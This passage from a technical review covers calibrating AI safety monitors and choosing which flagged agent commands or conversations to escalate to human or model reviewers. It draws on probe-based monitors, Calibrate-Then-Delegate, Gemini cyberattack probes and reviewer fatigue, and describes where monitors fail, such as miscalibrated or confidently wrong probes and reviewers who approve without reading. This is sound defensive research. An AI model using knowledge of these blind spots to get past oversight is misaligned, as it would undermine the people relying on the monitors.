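Each method estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another, with upper and lower bounds. The researchers chose training settings using held-out data from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and favored those with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 5%. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the ECE was typically below 10%. This suggests that calibration didn't collapse on less familiar data, but these limits aren't enough to tell how much worse it became.

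None of the four methods was best throughout. The size of the underlying model, and whether it had already been trained to score answers, mattered more than the choice of method. *RewardUQ* does not report the calibration of an ordinary single reward model in the same test, so it is unclear whether any of the methods improved on it.

The low ECE is also less impressive than it looks. The test counts every pair of answers in both orders, so exactly half of the cases have the answer "yes", and a model that always reported 50% would have an ECE of zero. The smaller models mostly reported probabilities near 50%.

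*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a larger gain for models that judge individual steps of reasoning. An ensemble combined with a second network trained on separate calibration data had an average Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.167 for the best competing method. Temperature scaling did worse than both methods on most measures. The result doesn't separate the ensemble's contribution from the second network's.

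Bayesian adapters have had more tests on exam questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that C-LoRA, an existing method, had an ECE of 6.5% on questions like those it was trained on, and 26% and 30% on unfamiliar chemistry and physics questions. A developer can't infer from these figures how a Bayesian guard model would do on a new kind of attack, and would need to test it on labelled attacks of that kind.

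## Calibrate-Then-Delegate: deciding which cases to escalate

Better risk estimates matter to a monitor's owner only if they lead to better decisions. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for turning probabilities into decisions, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

### What a review is worth

Suppose a review costs 1, a missed harm costs 100, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful cases they see. Letting a case through costs $100p$ on average, where $p$ is its probability of harm. Reviewing it costs 1, plus $20p$ for the harm that the reviewer misses. With review cost $c$, harm cost $L$ and catch rate $r$, the net benefit of escalating is

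$$V(p)=p\,r\,L-c=80p-1$$

It is positive when $p$ exceeds $c/(rL)=1/80$, or 1.25%.

In the base-rate example, a flagged command has an 8.3% risk of being harmful when 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, so reviewing it is worth 5.6. When 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the risk is 0.9%, and each review loses about 0.3.

Miscalibration leads to reviews that lose more than they gain. If a monitor gives a case 2% when its true risk is 0.5%, escalating it appears to gain 0.6 but actually loses 0.6, since $80\times0.005-1=-0.6$. Mistakes in the other direction can lose far more. A case with a true risk of 20% and a score of 1% goes unreviewed, which forgoes a gain of 15, whereas a needless review never loses more than 1. An error causes no loss if the score and the true risk are on the same side of the threshold. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* points out that the usual recalibration methods generally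 ignore this asymmetry.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a low ECE only loosely limits the loss from trusting a score. With the costs above, the loss from a wrong decision is at most 80 times the gap between the score and the true risk. An ECE of 0.01 therefore only limits the average loss from miscalibration to 0.8 per case, which is not much less than the cost of reviewing every case.

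Many monitors can also block a case without review. If blocking a safe command incurs a loss of 5 and reviewers never block safe commands, then at risk $p$ the expected loss is $5(1-p)$ for blocking and $1+20p$ for review. Blocking has the lower expected loss above a risk of 16%, so reviewers should get the cases between 1.25% and 16%.

### When a ranking is enough

Suppose reviewers can read exactly 50 cases a day. Each case takes the same effort to review, any harm would be equally severe, and a review is equally likely to catch it. The benefit of a review then rises with the probability of harm, so reviewers should read the 50 riskiest cases. They can find these with any score that ranks the cases correctly, however badly calibrated it is.

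Ranking cases by the probability of a mistake stops working when the costs of mistakes differ. For example, one case may have a 10% chance of a mistake that costs 10 to repair, and another a 2% chance of losing a database worth 1,000. If review catches 80% of mistakes, reviewing the first case prevents an expected loss of 0.8, and reviewing the second prevents 16. Ranking by probability still puts the first case ahead. Correcting the order requires probabilities that can be multiplied by the costs.

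A ranking also doesn't determine how many reviews to pay for. In the earlier example with ten commands, monitor C gave the two harmful commands 90% and the eight safe ones 60%. Reviewing its two highest-scored commands would catch both harmful ones, but applying the 1.25% threshold to its scores would mean reviewing all ten. With the calibrated monitor B, the same threshold would lead to four reviews. Calibration alone isn't enough, since monitor A always reports the base rate of 20% and would also lead to ten reviews. Simeone (2026) explains in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* that acting on a calibrated forecast as if it were true gives the lowest possible average loss for someone who sees only the forecast. That loss can still be high if the forecast contains little information.

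Calibrated probabilities also help a manager decide whether to add a reviewer when the queue is full. If the fiftieth case of the day has a 7.5% risk, reviewing it is worth 5, and no case with a lower risk should take its place. The limit of 50 has in effect raised the threshold from 1.25% to 7.5%. The manager can compare the 5 with the extra cost of finding another reviewer.

### High-stakes probes and the median score

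In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage monitor for conversations, such as those about medical advice, in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. They trained activation probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 and needed about a millionth of the computation of a language model monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

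The combined system scores every conversation with the probe, sends the uncertain ones to a language model, and averages the two scores. One such system used a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of the conversations and performed as well as using that model on all of them.

McKenzie and colleagues counted a conversation as uncertain if its score was close to the median, rather than 50%, because the probes were not well calibrated. On most datasets, the probes underestimated how many conversations were high-stakes. GPT-4o provided the labels, so these are errors relative to its judgement.

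Half of the test conversations were high-stakes by design, so the error could easily reverse direction in ordinary traffic. A score of 0.3 that means a 50% probability in this balanced data would mean a 0.1% probability if only 1 in 1,000 conversations were high-stakes.

Routing by the median score also depends on the share of conversations that are high-stakes. When half are, the median lies roughly where the scores of high-stakes and harmless conversations meet. When 1 in 1,000 is, the median belongs to a typical harmless conversation, and the routing would send the language model cases that nobody needs to check. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend this routing for real deployments.

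### Equal probabilities, unequal benefits

Even a perfectly calibrated probability of harm isn't enough to decide which cases to escalate, because reviewers can help with some cases more than others. Suppose two commands each have a 2% probability of harm. The first runs a short script that a reviewer can read, so they would catch 80% of harmful scripts like it. The second runs a compiled program that the reviewer can't inspect, so they would catch 10% of harmful programs like it. Escalating the first command gains $0.02\times80-1=0.6$. Escalating the second loses $1-0.02\times10=0.8$.

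A monitor that escalates whatever it is unsure about treats the two commands alike. It also never asks for help when it is confidently wrong, although a second opinion may be worth most in exactly those cases. McKenzie and colleagues' probe, for example, rated a conversation high-stakes because someone had carried a food delivery through an "emergency" exit, and changed its verdict when they removed that word. (Disagreement within an ensemble is a better guide than one model's uncertainty, but it also leaves out what the reviewer knows.)

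### How Calibrate-Then-Delegate works

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, first posted in April 2026, try to predict the benefit of asking directly. A cheap activation probe scores every input, and an "expert", in their tests a language model, is available at a higher cost. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, the delegation value is

$$v(x,y)=P_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x)$$

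The quantity $v$ is positive if the expert gives the correct label a higher probability than the probe does. Nobody knows the correct label of a new input, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict $v$ from the same activations. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the input and replaces the first probe's score with the expert's.

Two examples from the paper show what this changes. One was a wrist MRI report, labelled low-stakes. The safety probe correctly scored it 0.05, and the expert wrongly scored it about 1. Routing by the median would have sent the report to the expert, because 0.05 was close to the median score. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66, so the system kept the correct score. In the other example, a chatbot explained how to damage someone's car. The safety probe confidently rated the conversation low-stakes, while the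 expert correctly rated it high-stakes. The conversation ranked only 100th of 128 in uncertainty, so routing by the median would not have escalated it, but the second probe sent it to the expert.

The threshold has to keep the share of escalated inputs within a budget. Pona and colleagues start with the strictest threshold and use held-out inputs to test whether its true escalation rate is within the budget. They then test progressively looser thresholds until one fails. Looser thresholds always escalate at least as much, so they can approve an over-budget threshold only if the first one that is over budget passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The test leaves a margin, so with about 555 held-out inputs and a budget of 30%, a threshold passes only if it escalates roughly 27% of them or fewer.

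Before this test, Calibrate-Then-Delegate uses separate data to discard any threshold that sends more inputs to the expert than another without improving the results. The system can therefore use less than its full budget, unlike a method that always sends a fixed share of inputs to the expert.

### Accuracy and budget results

Pona and colleagues used four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, covering harmful chatbot requests, clinical notes, doctor–patient conversations and tool use. They trained the second probe on 1,380 examples and divided another 1,586 equally between calibration and evaluation. The probes read the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The strong expert was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The weak expert was the same Llama model, which was less accurate than the safety probe.

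The table shows the accuracy of a version that uses simpler probes and sends a fixed share of each batch to the expert, choosing the inputs with the highest predicted delegation value.

| Share sent to the expert | Strong expert | Weak expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| 10% | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| 20% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| 30% | 80.8% | 78.0% |

With the weak expert, accuracy fell slightly to 77.7% at a share of 50%, because by then many of the expert's answers were replacing better ones.

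The main comparison used stronger probes. With a budget of 35%, Calibrate-Then-Delegate was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than routing by the median with the strong expert, and 6.6 points more accurate with the weak one. Choosing better inputs to escalate explains most of the gain with the strong expert, since a version with a fixed quota had the same 2.8-point lead. When the budget rose to 80%, the full system still sent only about 35% of the inputs to the weak expert, which did worse than the probe on average on all four datasets.

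The budget guarantee also held. In 500 random splits of the data with a 30% budget, the system exceeded the budget on new inputs in 3% to 4% of trials, below the permitted 10%.

The method can also guarantee a minimum accuracy while escalating as few inputs as possible. With a target of 80% accuracy, it fell short in 5.6% of 500 trials, while picking a threshold that had reached 80% on the calibration data fell short in 43.6%. But the method found no acceptable threshold in a third of the trials, and otherwise escalated an average of 45% of inputs, compared with 21% for the simpler approach.

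These results are good evidence that a monitor can learn when a second opinion helps, but they don't show that the method would find rare harm in ordinary traffic. The second probe's predictions correlated only moderately with the true delegation values (0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one), and half of the test inputs were high-stakes. If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, so a monitor could meet a guarantee of 80% accuracy without catching any harm. The delegation value also counts a corrected false alarm as much as a caught harm. Given the costs above, a developer would do better to train the second probe to predict how much cost an expert's answer would save.

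### Setting the costs for Gemini's monitor

Google DeepMind specified how much each type of error mattered when it developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

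The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for missed attacks apply to error rates, not to individual errors. Because attacks are rare, the larger weight on false alarms doesn't mean that one false alarm is considered worse than one missed attack. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, the weights are right for someone who considers a missed attack about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1 in 100,000 is an attack, they imply a ratio of about 10,000.

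Their combined system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends all other requests to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide. Escalating more requests than the optimal share raised the error, as it did with Pona and colleagues' weak expert.

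### Probabilities or prediction sets

A monitor can also give its user a conformal prediction set, for example at the 95% level. Hullman and colleagues compare such sets with calibrated probabilities as aids to human decisions.

For someone who wants the lowest average cost, the calibrated probability is the better aid because it leads directly to a decision. A prediction set doesn't show which of its labels is more likely, so this person has no single best way to use it. Even a command whose 95% set contains only "safe" may need a review. If the 95% applied to that particular command, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee, the risk could still be as high as 5%, four times the threshold for a review.

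The case for prediction sets is stronger for people who want to avoid bad outcomes with high probability. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that well-designed prediction sets contain all the information these people need. They should choose the action whose worst outcome among the labels in the set is best.

Suppose the set for a command contains both "safe" and "unsafe". With the costs above, the worst-case cost is 100 for allowing the command, 21 for reviewing it and 5 for blocking it. The cautious rule therefore blocks the command whether its risk is 6% or 60%. At 6%, the average cost is 6 for allowing, 2.2 for reviewing and 4.7 for blocking, so someone who trusts the probability would ask for a review.

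Simeone notes that this kind of caution limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1 million, someone who wants to avoid losses with 95% probability can ignore the danger. Simeone suggests looking instead at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is 200,000 in this example.

People don't always follow either rule. Hullman and colleagues cite experiments in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from a prediction set, and interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule dangerous conditions in or out. Sets can save a lot of attention when there are hundreds of possible labels, but they probably help less when the only question is whether a command is safe.

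Reviewers may also have information that the monitor lacks. If an engineer remembers that the team agreed this morning to delete the old branches, the monitor's 8% risk may be right for commands of this kind but too high for this one. Hullman and colleagues point out that calibration makes a probability trustworthy only for people without that extra information. Prediction sets have the same problem because their guarantee also depends on the information available to the model.

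### Reviewers who miss things

A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. At that rate the escalation threshold rises from 1.25% to 7.4%, since each review prevents less harm. Among testers who had answered 50 or more prompts, the refusal rate was around 5%, which would raise the threshold to 20%. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but the figure is consistent with users approving without reading.

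If reviewers become less careful as their workload grows, escalating more cases can let more harm through. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 commands that a coding agent might run. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, after which its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%.

| Cases before fatigue sets in | Best share to escalate | Dangerous commands missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
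|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The direction seems plausible given Anthropic's test, but the best share for a real team could be very different.

It isn't always clear what a reviewer should catch, either. Turan had a language model label the 125 commands three times, as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model labeled 87 commands safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious role.

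A developer also cannot infer the review workload from the accuracy of a monitor or agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of cases and the other for 29.6%. The paper also cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defects.

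*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known bad outputs among the cases that reviewers receive and measuring how many they catch. This estimates the catch rate in the escalation formula. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted cases, the 95% interval is about 67% to 89%, which puts the threshold between 1.1% and 1.5%. That is precise enough for most purposes, provided the planted cases are about as hard to spot as real ones. The paper also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

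### Putting a cost on catastrophe

The cost of a rare disaster is the hardest number to supply. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The economist Charles Jones, who wrote the paper, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability of catastrophe would justify economically large actions.

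The same value implies extremely low review thresholds for a monitor. If a review costs $10 and reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, an action that might kill one person is worth reviewing if the risk is above 1 in 800,000. For an action that might kill 1,000 people, the threshold is 1 in 800 million. Confirming that a group of cases is below even the higher threshold would take about 2.4 million labelled cases, none of them harmful. A monitor's risk estimate of 1 in a million therefore depends almost entirely on its model's assumptions.

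The cost is also uncertain. The $10 million figure is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to individuals, and it may not apply to a disaster that kills millions. If the probability and the cost could each be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the expected harm could be off by a factor of 100.

For such cases, it may be better to decide what to escalate by the type of action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and requiring human review for irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. A developer can apply this policy without estimating a probability for each action, but it works only if the actions that need review are rare enough for reviewers to read each one carefully.
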